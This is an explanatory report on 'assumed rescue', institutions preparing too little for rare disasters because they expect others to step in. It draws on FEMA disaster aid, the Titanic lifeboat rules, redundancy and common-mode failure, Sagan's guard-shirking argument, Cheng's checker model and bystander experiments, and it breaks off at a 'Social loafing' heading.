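# Assumed rescue by others as a cause of institutional under-preparedness for rare catastrophes

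## What it means for an institution to assume rescue

Institutions sometimes prepare too little for a rare disaster because they expect someone else to deal with it. For example, a town on a river that floods badly about once a century decides not to buy pumps because its council expects the national government to send some when the water rises. Nobody on the council has asked whether the government has agreed to do that, whether it owns enough pumps for every town on the river, or how long the lorries would take to arrive. In most years the decision saves the town a little money and does no harm.

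"Assumed rescue" is a working label for this kind of reliance. An institution assumes rescue when three conditions hold together:

1. It expects another party, the rescuer, to catch, repair or pay for its failure.
2. Because of that expectation, it prepares less than it otherwise would.
3. It never checked whether the rescuer had agreed to help, had the means to help and could help soon enough, or it did check and misjudged the answer.

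A town that meets all three conditions may still be lucky, because the government may have plenty of pumps and send them in time. Under-preparedness therefore needs a separate definition. An institution is under-prepared if it has prepared less than it would have if it had known what the rescuer would do.

American local governments closely resemble the imaginary council. After a major disaster, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) can pay to repair public buildings, and it spent about $22.3 billion on such repairs between 2000 and 2018. Lingle (2019), in *Incentivizing Local Governments to Manage Disaster Risk More Effectively*, argued that many state and local governments count on this money and so fail to buy insurance or invest in reducing damage. They are relying on political precedent, because the president must first declare a major disaster and even then FEMA may not pay.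 Lingle inferred the effect from the incentives and called it likely, but did not measure it.

A rescuer can also stop agreeing to help while everyone's plans stay the same. After floods in July 2026, FEMA refused Texas's request for aid to individual households (Texas Public Radio, *FEMA won't help Texans after July 2026 floods*, 2026). The month before, Nim Kidd, the state's emergency management chief, had told legislators that Texas was paying $37 million, or 2 percent, of its $1.9 billion emergency-response budget for 2027, with federal funds covering the rest. Texas therefore depends heavily on one outside party, though the figure does not prove that the state prepared less than it would have alone. In Washington state, officials found in 2025 that meeting every federal indicator for public assistance was not enough to get it (Homeland Security Newswire, *Trump Denies Disaster Aid, Tells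 States to Do More*).

The speed of rescue can also change. An Associated Press analysis, published by KIRO 7 as *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid*, found that states in President Trump's second term  waited an average of a month and a half after requesting a major disaster declaration. The average was less than two weeks for every president from George H. W. Bush to Obama. Trump had still approved about 65 requests and denied more than two dozen, so a state that expected help was usually right, but one that had planned for a two-week wait would, on average, have waited about a month longer.

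### Three forms of the expectation

An institution can expect a rescuer to step in before a failure does harm, while the harm is unfolding, or after it.

Some institutions expect another check to catch a failure. Safety engineers deliberately build systems with several checks. They call it redundancy when more than one component or person can do the same safety task; the American nuclear regulator, the NRC (2016), gives the example of several pumps where one would do. Defence in depth is the wider practice of placing protections in successive layers, each of which should hold if the one before it fails. The NRC's glossary entry *Defense in depth* adds that a plant should not rely exclusively on any single layer, however robust. An institution is assuming rescue when the people responsible for one layer do less because the other layers exist. If an inspector gives a weld only a quick look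 because a colleague will X-ray it, the two checks give less protection than two full checks would. Formal models of shared checking show that under some conditions an added backup brings no gain at all. Aviation security before September 2001 may be an example of assumed rescue.

Other institutions expect help to arrive in time. In 1911 an advisory committee to the Board of Trade, the British ministry that regulated shipping, considered how many lifeboats large passenger ships should carry. It recommended exempting ships with efficient watertight compartments and a wireless set from carrying the additional boats its scale otherwise required. During the *Testimony of Sir Walter J. Howell* at the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry into the loss of the Titanic in 1912, the Attorney-General said he took the committee's reasoning to be that a damaged ship that stayed afloat for a few hours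 on a regular Atlantic route could call other vessels there, which would probably save her passengers. The exemption would have cut the boat space required on the Titanic from 14,525 cubic feet to 8,300.

The Titanic's rescue was slower than that. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in *Means taken to Procure Assistance*, recorded that she sent her first distress signal at 12.15 a.m. and her last at 2.17, minutes before she sank. The Carpathia answered from 58 miles away. A nearer ship, the Californian, received none of the wireless messages because her only operator was asleep. The inquiry's *Rescue by the SS Carpathia* records that the Carpathia arrived at about 4 a.m. and took 712 people from the boats. The exemption played no part in equipping the Titanic, which carried 11,325 cubic feet of boats, but the recommendation shows how officials reasoned. It made a wireless set a reason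 for carrying fewer boats, although wireless helps only if another ship is near and someone on board is listening. The same issue arose on land at Japanese nuclear plants before the Fukushima accident.

An institution may also accept that the failure will happen and that no help will prevent the damage, but expect others to bear the loss. Lingle's uninsured public buildings are an example, and American mortgage finance before 2008 may be another. Such an institution can be wrong about whether others will pay, how much and how soon.

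These expectations often occur together. The town without pumps may also have no insurance and may trust a national agency to inspect its flood wall.

Assumed rescue is not an established term, and no settled theory covers all three forms. Engineers and organisational researchers study reliance on other checks as a problem of redundancy. Psychologists study diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less duty to act when others could act too, mainly through experiments on bystanders. In economics, Kousky and Michel-Kerjan trace interest in the effects of government relief to Buchanan's 1975 work on the Samaritan's dilemma, in which a helper who is unwilling to refuse aid gives the other party a reason to spend too little on protection. Economists call the same effect charity hazard when disaster relief replaces insurance, and writers on banking discuss it in relation to firms that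 are "too big to fail". This report uses assumed rescue as a working label for all of these subjects, and also considers whether the institution ever checked that rescue would come.

### Ideas that resemble it

Assumed rescue resembles a sound division of labour. A hospital rightly relies on the fire brigade instead of keeping its own fire engines. The brigade has a duty to come, the station is close, the crews know the building, and the hospital has fitted alarms and fire doors that will hold a fire back until they arrive. The hospital spends less because it expects help, but it has checked that the brigade is willing, equipped and close enough to provide it. If the city then closes the nearest station and the hospital does not review its fire plan, its reliance becomes an assumption, even though its own behaviour has not changed.

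After Hurricanes Katrina and Charley, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, interviewed hospital and nursing-home administrators in Mississippi and Florida. GAO's *Disaster Preparedness* (2006) describes facilities that had contracts with transport companies but could not get vehicles because several facilities were competing for the same ones. The federal evacuation system offered little backup. It began at airports and similar assembly points, had no ambulances to bring patients there, and had no standing arrangements for nursing-home residents. Federal departments also disagreed about who was responsible for getting patients to the assembly points. The Department of Defense assigned this to state and local governments, while the Department of Homeland Security said that the federal government steps in once those governments are overwhelmed. The transport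 companies had agreed to help, but the administrators had not established that the companies could serve every facility at once. It is not clear whether relying on these companies led the administrators to prepare less, since they had also arranged several days of food, fuel and staffing.

Moral hazard means taking more risk because another party bears part of the loss. Brookings' *Inviting Danger* (2021) applies the idea to individuals, firms and local governments that federal spending shields from the cost of their own decisions. The usual example, which appears in CAES Field Report's *At risk homeowners may forgo flood insurance*, is a car owner who leaves the car unlocked because the insurer will replace it if it is stolen. The insurer may be worse off, but the owner has read the policy and is right to expect a new car, so the owner has not assumed rescue.

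Towns are harder to classify. When FEMA decides whether a disaster qualifies for aid, it looks at whether damage to uninsured assets exceeds a certain amount per head, as Bloomberg reported in *Why local governments don't pay for costly disaster insurance* (2021). A council that leaves its buildings uninsured so that damage to them will count is an example of moral hazard, but it has understood the rule correctly. If it also takes for granted that the president will approve the aid, it is assuming rescue as well.

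Some institutions prepare too little because they believe that no failure will happen, which is different from assuming that someone else will rescue them. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, mentions a pilot who decided that his three engines could not all be failing, because the odds against it were a million to one. *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* describes a "safe development paradox", in which federal efforts to make dangerous areas safer increased the potential for catastrophic losses there. A town behind a federal levee could be making either assumption. Its council is assuming rescue if it knows that levees fail but plans no evacuation because it trusts federal engineers to find and mend any weak stretch. If the townspeople think the river cannot reach them, they are wrong about the hazard instead.

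One official can hold several of these beliefs at once. Sir Alfred Chalmers was the Board of Trade's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, and in his *Testimony* to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry he explained why he had left the lifeboat scale unchanged. He said that the safety record was clean, that bigger ships were stronger, and that agreed routes lowered the risk of collision and ice. He thought a crew could quickly handle only about sixteen boats, with some supplementary ones, and that extra boats would need extra seamen who would have nothing else to do on the voyage. He added that wireless had become common and that shipowners were already carrying more boats than the scale required. Of these reasons, only wireless clearly involves rescue by others. The record, the routes and the stronger hulls were reasons to expect no disaster, and the objection to idle seamen was about cost.

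Assumed rescue differs from plain cost-cutting in that the institution would not have made the same saving if it had expected no rescuer. Chalmers told counsel that the commercial value of the ship had been a subsidiary consideration, but that can no longer be tested. A council with no money might record in its minutes that the national government will send pumps. If the council could not have bought pumps anyway, that statement is an excuse, and the council lacks pumps because it is poor.

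Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can look the same from outside as assumed rescue. Two regulators might both accept a manufacturer's own safety tests without repeating them, one because its officials hope for jobs with the manufacturer and the other because its officials believe the manufacturer's engineers would have found any fault. Only the second is assuming rescue. In practice the motives mix. INSEAD Knowledge's *Can We Stop Giants From Failing Us?* reports that Boeing both designed and certified the flight-control system at the centre of two 737 MAX crashes, and blames both a lax regulator and overconfidence shared by the regulator and the company. Chalmers thought it better to leave the number of lifeboats to the shipowners' discretion than to fix a stricter scale, but his answers don't settle whether he was deferring to the owners or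 sincerely counting on them.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence that an institution assumed rescue is a document in which officials name the rescuer as a reason for doing less. The 1911 recommendation comes close, because its terms mention the wireless set. But officials may name a rescuer to justify a decision they had already made, and they may never write down an expectation they all share. Such documents are therefore stronger evidence when they predate the failure, and their absence proves little.

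A change in preparation when a backup appears or disappears is better evidence of cause. In *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance*, Landry, Turner and Petrolia (2021) looked for such a change among households. They used a 2010 survey that asked property owners near the American Gulf Coast how likely they thought they were to qualify for various kinds of government aid, including grants for home repairs. They excluded households that might already have received aid, because recipients must buy flood insurance, which left 548. People who expect aid may differ from their neighbours in other ways, so the researchers used the local history of federal grants and local political representation to isolate differences in expectation that did not come from the household itself. They estimated that households that expected to qualify were 25 to 42 percent less likely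 to hold flood insurance.

The result depends heavily on that statistical step. An earlier analysis of the same survey had found that people who expected aid were more likely to be insured. The estimate is wrong if federal grants and political representation affect insurance other than through expectations of aid. The other studies that Landry and colleagues review disagree. In New York City, homeowners who expected federal aid were less inclined to raise their houses above flood level, while in Germany homeowners who expected relief did more to protect theirs. Results for whole countries also vary. *Aid, natural disasters and the samaritan's dilemma*, a World Bank working paper, used deaths from disasters between 1980 and 2002 as a stand-in for poor preparation. It found that foreign aid displaced preparation for storms, with mixed evidence for floods and earthquakes.

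None of these studies tests whether the expectation was mistaken. A homeowner who skips insurance and then receives a grant looks the same in the data as one who skips it and receives nothing. To show assumed rescue, an investigator would also have to establish what the rescuer had agreed to, what it owned and how long it would take to help.

American disaster policy may soon offer a test of whether institutions under-prepare because they expect rescue. In October 2026 Cameron Hamilton, the head of FEMA, told state officials that every state must hold adequate financial reserves, and said that changes could begin within six months. The federal government was still approving disaster aid at the time, according to a Politico article quoted in Miller's *FEMA chief tells states to prepare to go it alone on disasters* (2026). If states now build reserves that they could have afforded earlier,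 the timing will suggest that they had kept reserves low because they expected federal money. The result will be hard to interpret, however, because the federal government's plans are unclear. Eric Forand, Vermont's emergency management director, had already complained in Vermont Public's *When the next disaster hits, Vermont doesn't know what version of FEMA* (2025) that his office could not find a solution without knowing the problem.

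### Why the assumption can last for decades

An institution can find out whether its expectation of rescue is correct only when something fails, and a rare failure may take longer than a career to arrive. In the special flood hazard areas on American flood maps, a flood has an estimated 1 percent chance of happening in any year. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of *n* years without a flood is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 83 percent for 18 years and about 60 percent for 50. A council in such an area would more likely than not go 50 years without finding out whether anyone would send pumps.

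The British lifeboat scale had not changed for eighteen years when the Titanic sank. Lord Mersey, who presided over the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, asked Sir Walter Howell of the Marine Department why. Howell said he was not competent to answer and referred him to Chalmers, the professional officer, who pointed to the clean record. When asked why the Board had not acted on another recommendation, Chalmers said the Board had never had "a case brought before us of inefficiency", though he maintained that it took its precautions in advance, while a ship was being built.

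A clean record is some evidence that ships seldom sink, but not of how soon another vessel would reach one that did. People still tend to find the record reassuring, which the INSEAD researchers call a confidence trap: when a risk has not yet led to failure, it comes to seem worth taking again. Staff also leave. Chalmers had retired by the time the Titanic sailed, and his successor had inherited both the lifeboat scale and the reasons for not changing it.

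Ordinary emergencies can strengthen the assumption of rescue because they test the rescuer, but only under easy conditions. American presidents often declare disasters, and Kousky and Michel-Kerjan count a record 99 declarations in 2011. A local official who has seen federal money arrive after several floods has some reason to expect it after the next. A nursing home that has moved its residents once, on a quiet day, may have found the transport company punctual, but in a hurricane every home in the district calls the same company on the same afternoon, and it may not have enough vehicles for them all.

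## Why adding a backup can leave a system no safer

Engineers add backups because multiplying two small chances of failure gives a much smaller one. Suppose a pump has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, and a second pump with the same chance of failure could do the whole job alone. If the failures are independent, meaning that one pump's failure doesn't make the other's more likely, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100 million. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) uses the same figures to explain why regulators depend on redundancy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, requires each safety-critical element to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm that rate by running a part until it breaks. Engineers can instead test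 each part to a modest standard and multiply the results.

### When one cause disables every copy

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, which stopped all four engines. The engines restarted once the plane had glided down out of the cloud, and the crew landed in Jakarta. As Downer explains, a 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, and the aviation industry thought the loss of all four so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. Confidence in the spare engines had left pilots untrained for losing all of them.

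This was a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent protections at once. Downer's other cases show how varied these shared causes can be. The Ariane 5 rocket had two identical guidance computers. On its first flight, in 1996, the software in one produced a number too large for it to handle, so it shut down and passed control to the other, which reached the same result and shut down milliseconds later. On a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, the same staff had serviced all three engines and refitted each one's oil lines without the rings that stop leaks. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems that the crew needed to control the plane. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes cascading failures, which spread from one part to another, from failures with a common external cause. By those definitions,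 the DC-10 suffered a cascade, while the ash cloud was an external cause.

A backup may also have failed already without anyone noticing. In 1995 the FAA criticised the rudder control on the Boeing 737, in which one sliding part handled most movements and another served as a reserve. The system rarely used the reserve part, so that part could fail undetected and leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods.

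Even a small share of failures with a common cause makes it much more likely that both pumps will fail. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, puts that share at typically one tenth of all failures. If one tenth of the pump's failures come from causes that would stop both pumps, the pair will fail about once in 100,000 years, a thousand times more often than multiplying their separate failure probabilities would suggest. A third pump would barely help, because adding copies cannot bring the risk below that of the common cause.

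The second pump is still worth having, because on these figures it prevents nine out of ten failures. In *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009) similarly called unqualified criticism of redundancy misguided. They found that the value of a backup depends on how prevalent common causes are, how many backups there are and what they cost.

Engineers try to keep backups independent by making them different from one another, which they call design diversity. They may ask two teams to write the same program in different languages, or build one instrument that works from temperature and another that works from pressure. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft over wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. Downer reports experiments in which diverse designs were safer than identical copies but less safe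 than fully independent parts would have been. One reason is that designers tend to share assumptions about which conditions are normal. A 20-pound swan will strain any engine built to swallow birds of under 4 pounds, whoever designed it. *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures* (Littlewood, 1996) showed that diversity can in theory do even better than independence, if the conditions that defeat one design are the ones the other handles best.

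Airliners generally turn out to be as safe as regulators predict, but Downer attributes little of this to the calculations. The FAA has long records for earlier aircraft and requires new aircraft to resemble them closely. Regulators of technologies with a shorter history must rely much more directly on the calculations.

### Three ways for redundancy to backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts testifying to Congress called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could leave the sites less secure. He described three ways redundancy can backfire: common-mode failure, social shirking and overcompensation.

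An added component can introduce a new common-mode failure. Sagan gives the example of engines on a large aircraft, in extracts reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. Each extra engine makes it more likely that at least one will keep running, but also more likely that one will explode or catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan assumed for illustration that 40 percent of engine failures would disable all the other engines.

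Downer gives a version with deliberately terrible engines. Each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The plane can fly on any one working engine. With two engines, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.99<sup>2</sup>, or 1.99 percent, and the chance that both stop without exploding is 0.09<sup>2</sup>, or 0.81 percent, for a total risk of 2.8 percent. With four engines, the chance that all stop without exploding is close to zero, but the chance of an explosion rises to 3.9 percent. If the share of failures that are explosions is Sagan's 40 percent instead of Downer's one in ten, a plane with three engines is more dangerous (11.5 percent) than a plane with one (10 percent). Boeing did a similar calculation with realistic numbers and concluded that the 777 would be safer with two engines than with three or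 more. At a nuclear site, the equivalent of the exploding engine is a guard who is secretly working for the attackers, and a site that hires more guards is more likely to hire one.

Social shirking happens when people do less because they believe that others will make up for it. Sagan argued that writers on technical safety rarely examine it because redundancy theory began with machines. Guards know about one another, unlike a main pump and its spare. Of Sagan's three mechanisms, shirking is the closest to assumed rescue.

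Overcompensation means using up the extra safety by taking more risk. Sagan cites research which found that laws requiring childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. His most detailed case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after a launch in exceptionally cold weather. A critical joint in its booster rocket had two sealing rings, called O-rings. The secondary ring was supposed to hold if the primary one leaked, but the cold had made both less resilient. On the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned about the effect of the cold. Four senior managers there had supported a delay, but they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the secondary ring. One of them later said he had asked himself what would happen if the engineers were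 right about the primary ring, and had concluded that "the secondary O-ring would seat".

The official inquiry into the launch instead stressed political pressure to go ahead that month, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that officials were following rules that had come to treat abnormal risks as acceptable. Sagan replied that Vaughan had not explained why the managers followed the rules that night instead of demanding more time. The timing supports Sagan, since the managers changed their minds after they were reminded of the backup. However, the manager gave his explanation only after the accident.

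### How large the effects are

Whether shirking makes a site less secure or merely wastes money depends on how much people slacken. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that nobody had published data on this and that Sagan's conclusion depended heavily on the numbers he had assumed. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, two guards stop 84 percent of attacks, four stop 76 percent, and six stop none because none of them makes any effort.

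Bunn then changed one assumption, so that each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. Five guards then stop about 92 percent of attacks, and performance declines slowly as more are added. With a multiplier of 0.95, five guards stop about 99 percent. Bunn thought multiplication more plausible because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that effort collapses once there are more than a handful of guards.

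He also gave reasons why a guard might become more effective as the force grows. Guards at some American nuclear plants had said that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force could also assign two people to every critical task and would suffer less from a single traitor. But he added hazards that Sagan had not mentioned, including tired guards on longer shifts and hurried background checks on new recruits.

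Bunn suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already had to undergo. But guards know when an exercise is taking place, and he expected these artificial conditions to reduce shirking, so a good result would not show how closely the same guards watch the fence on an ordinary night.

Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, objected that redundancy had little relevance to the subject. According to Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, Apostolakis doubted that adding guards counted as redundancy, because one guard may not be able to do the job alone. If it takes ten guards to repel an attack, the tenth is a necessary part of the defence rather than a backup. Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, was closer to Sagan. Ghaffarzadegan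 summarises Carroll as arguing that the most important effect of redundancy is that it makes people feel safe.

Ghaffarzadegan also tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation published in *Risk Analysis* in 2008. The simulated system needs ten guards and starts with eight. Its managers hire more whenever they think security is below target, though they are slow to notice changes and hiring takes time. With none of Sagan's mechanisms switched on, security rises to the target and stays there.

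Adding infiltrators among the guards, a form of common-mode failure, made the system backfire. The managers could properly supervise only ten guards, so a larger force let in more infiltrators, and security began to fall before it reached the target. The managers responded by hiring still more guards, which reduced security further.

To model shirking, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that guards work at full effectiveness until the force exceeds the number needed. Their effectiveness falls to 0.7 when the force is 1.2 times that number, and to 0.55 when it is at least twice that number. If ten guards are needed, twelve do the work of only 8.4 fully effective guards, but twenty do the work of eleven. Shirking alone therefore wasted effort without stopping security from reaching its target. When infiltrators were also present, shirking made the decline steeper, because managers hired extra guards to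 make up for the slackness and so let in more infiltrators.

Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire either. Managers opened more risky facilities when they felt secure and used them less when security fell. Over a longer period, however, the number of facilities grew until even a weak enemy was dangerous and infiltrators could easily upset the system. In the simulation, the remedy that worked was increasing supervisory capacity along with the number of guards.

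The simulation cannot show how real guards behave, because Ghaffarzadegan chose the curves. Its result on shirking depends on the assumption that effectiveness levels off above zero, whereas in Sagan's model it reaches zero at the sixth guard. Only evidence about real people, such as laboratory experiments on groups, can show which assumption is more realistic.

### Checkers who rely on one another

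Sagan, Bunn and Ghaffarzadegan all assumed a rate of slackening, but Cheng's short working paper *Redundancy and Reliability* (2005) derived one from the checkers' incentives. In Cheng's model, *n* people independently check a system that contains an error with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>. Each misses the error with probability *p*, and the system crashes if they all miss it, so the probability of a crash is *p*<sub>0</sub>*p*<sup>*n*</sup>. After a crash, every checker suffers a punishment *B*. Checking takes effort *c*(*p*), which is zero for someone who never looks and rises ever more steeply as the miss rate approaches zero.

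Each checker chooses the miss rate that minimises expected punishment plus effort, given what the others are doing. If all of them choose the same rate, none can gain by changing it when

*p*<sub>0</sub>*p*<sup>*n*−1</sup>*B* = −*c*′(*p*).

The left side is the fall in expected punishment from a little more vigilance, and the right side is what that vigilance costs. When a colleague joins the team, the left side shrinks, because someone else will probably catch whatever this checker misses. Each checker therefore slackens, and *p* rises. Multiplying both sides by *p* and dividing by *B* shows what happens to the system:

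probability of a crash = *p*<sub>0</sub>*p*<sup>*n*</sup> = −*p* *c*′(*p*)/*B*.

Whether an extra checker helps therefore depends on the shape of the cost curve. Under Cheng's condition, the probability of a crash falls only if the elasticity of the marginal cost of checking is greater than 1. This elasticity, the size of *p* *c*″(*p*)/*c*′(*p*), is the percentage by which the marginal cost falls when the miss rate rises by 1 percent. If it is high, the effort saved by relaxing further shrinks quickly, so people relax only a little and the extra checker helps. If it is low, relaxing further continues to save a lot of effort, and people relax so much that the system becomes less safe.

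Some invented numbers show how different the outcomes can be. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be 0.1 and *B* be 1, and consider three possible effort costs:

- 0.001(−ln *p*), for which the elasticity is exactly 1.
- 0.001(−ln *p* + 10(1 − *p*)), for which it is 1/(1 + 10*p*) and so always below 1. The additional term could stand for paperwork that a checker must complete for every error caught.
- 0.001(1/*p* − 1), for which it is 2.

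| Checkers | Elasticity 1: miss rate | Elasticity 1: crash probability | Elasticity below 1: miss rate | Elasticity below 1: crash probability | Elasticity 2: miss rate | Elasticity 2: crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.0010 | 1.1% | 0.0011 | 10.0% | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 10.0% | 0.0010 | 16.2% | 0.0026 | 21.5% | 0.0046 |
| 3 | 21.5% | 0.0010 | 35.8% | 0.0046 | 31.6% | 0.0032 |

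When the elasticity is 1, the slackening exactly cancels the benefit of each new checker. When it is below 1, three checkers allow about four times as many crashes as one. Two checkers together also put in about 40 percent more effort than a lone checker, yet allow more crashes. When the elasticity is 2, extra checkers do make the system safer, but by less than if each had kept the lone checker's miss rate of 10 percent. At that rate, the probability of a crash with two checkers would have been 0.001 instead of 0.0046.

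Cheng solved the model only for teams in which everyone behaves alike. When the elasticity is below 1, another arrangement is also stable, in which one named person does all the checking. That person expects no help and so misses only 1.1 percent of errors. For each unit of vigilance, a colleague who began to check would expend 0.011 in effort but reduce their expected punishment by only about 0.0011, so the colleagues stay idle. Their presence leaves the probability of a crash at 0.0011, the same as for a lone checker.

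Two people who began by sharing the work equally could end up with only one of them checking. Suppose each misses 16.2 percent of errors, and then one improves slightly and misses 15 percent. The other now does best by missing 20 percent, and the first then does best by missing only 10 percent. At that point the other gains by not checking at all.

In the volunteer's dilemma, a model by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann, several people notice a problem and each chooses whether to act. All of them benefit if at least one acts, but anyone who acts bears a personal loss. Let *r* be that loss divided by the benefit, with *r* less than 1. Someone who is alone will always act. Now suppose a group of *n* people can't agree on who should act, and each waits with the same probability *q*. Acting and waiting are equally attractive when *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup> = *r*, because a person who waits misses the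 benefit only if everyone else waits too. The probability that nobody acts is then *q*<sup>*n*</sup>, or *r*<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup>.

If the burden of acting equals a tenth of the benefit, there is a 1% chance that neither of two people acts and about a 7.7% chance that none of ten does. This chance approaches 10% as the group grows. Here too, naming a volunteer solves the problem, since the others can safely do nothing if they know who will act.

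### What the models assume

In Cheng's model every checker suffers the full punishment, *B*, after a crash, but real backups often face less. When the elasticity is 1, the probability of a crash in the example is 0.001/*B*, so halving the punishment doubles the risk. An agency that nobody would blame for a crash has no reason in the model to check anything. An institution that expects a bailout also faces a smaller *B*, as American mortgage firms may have done before 2008. Cheng leaves out professional pride and supervision, which could keep checkers working even when the punishment is small. The model also omits common-mode failures, which would add to the risk however hard everyone worked.

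Both Cheng's model and the volunteer's dilemma also assume that people correctly anticipate what the others will do. Cheng's checkers know how hard their colleagues are working, and Diekmann's bystanders know how likely the others are to act, though they may still prepare too little for the good of the group. An institution that assumes rescue may badly misjudge the help available, and the risk can then be higher than either model predicts. In the earlier example, two checkers with an elasticity of 1 should each miss 10 percent of errors. If each wrongly believes that the other misses only 5 percent, each does best to miss 20 percent. The probability of a crash then rises from 0.001 to 0.004, while both still believe it is 0.001.

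## Why people and groups leave action to others

Sagan, Bunn and Ghaffarzadegan had to guess how much less careful a guard becomes when other guards are present. Psychologists have measured how much people hold back when others could act, and have identified several reasons. People may feel less responsible, take other people's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, work less hard when nobody can see their share of the result, or check less carefully because someone else is checking. Only some of these reasons involve expecting someone else to come to the rescue.

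### Diffusion of responsibility

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) staged a medical emergency for 72 psychology students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a room and discussed college life over an intercom with other students, whose voices were recordings. One voice belonged to a man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Some students believed that only they could hear him, and others believed that one or four more people could. Only one microphone worked at a time, so nobody could find out what the other listeners were doing. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and find an assistant, and ended the session after six minutes.

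The main comparison used 52 women. The last column below uses a formula from the paper. If each of *n* listeners independently reports with probability *P*, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Listeners, including the participant | Participants | Reported by the end of the seizure | Average time | Chance that at least one listener reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
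| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

By the end of the seizure, the victim was about as likely to get help with one listener as with five. Each person in the larger group was less likely to report the seizure, which almost exactly cancelled the benefit of having more people, as happens in Cheng's model when the elasticity is 1. Help also came later in the larger group. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, the victim had about a 50 percent chance of having been helped if there was one listener and no chance if there were five.

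Darley and Latané suggested that listeners share the duty to act, that they share the blame for not acting, and that each can suppose someone else has already gone for help. The experiment can't separate listeners who assumed rescue, because they supposed help was on its way, from those who merely expected to escape blame. Afterwards, the students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did. If people don't notice this influence, officials may not record it in their minutes.

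In one variation, five women believed that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward. If people were leaving the problem to the most capable person, these women should have held back more than the other participants. All five reported the seizure, taking 60 seconds on average. Five people are too few to prove much, and fetching an assistant takes no medical skill, but the result does not support the idea that people were deferring to an expert.

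### Pluralistic ignorance

In Latané and Darley's model, as summarised in EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, a bystander must notice an event and interpret it as an emergency before deciding whether they are responsible for acting. Diffusion of responsibility affects that decision. Pluralistic ignorance affects the interpretation, because people who are privately unsure see that nobody else looks alarmed and conclude that there is no reason for alarm.

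In 1968, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room through a vent while male students filled in questionnaires. When students were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke within six minutes. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38 percent of the groups. If each had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have done so in about 98 percent of the groups. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only one in ten reported it. Students who did not report the smoke tended to explain it as something harmless, such as steam.

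A student who mistakes smoke for steam isn't relying on anyone else to deal with it, but one who thinks "if this were dangerous, the staff would have come by now" is assuming rescue. The experiment measured only behaviour, which is the same in both cases. In the seizure study, by contrast, the students couldn't see or hear one another's reactions, so pluralistic ignorance cannot explain the result.

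### What later studies of bystanders changed

The seizure study opens with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours were said to have watched without calling the police. Manning, Levine and Collins showed in 2007 that the available evidence does not support that story. The experiments don't depend on the story, but it had made inaction look like a crowd's normal response.

A 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. People were less likely to help when others were present, but the effect was modest on average, and weaker in dangerous emergencies and when an attacker was there. One explanation for the weaker effect is that people recognise dangerous emergencies more quickly. Another is that other bystanders can physically support anyone who steps in.

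Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. In nine out of ten, at least one bystander did something to help, and victims were more likely to receive help when more bystanders were present. This could be true even if each person was less likely to act in a larger crowd, because there were more people who might help.

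These findings narrow the claim. A street fight is easy to recognize, but the problems that institutions overlook are often ambiguous, like the smoke. Examples include a slightly unusual reading and an audit finding that might mean nothing. The later studies suggest that bystanders hold one another back more in such cases than in a fight, though a student in a waiting room has much less time and information than an inspector.

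### Social loafing

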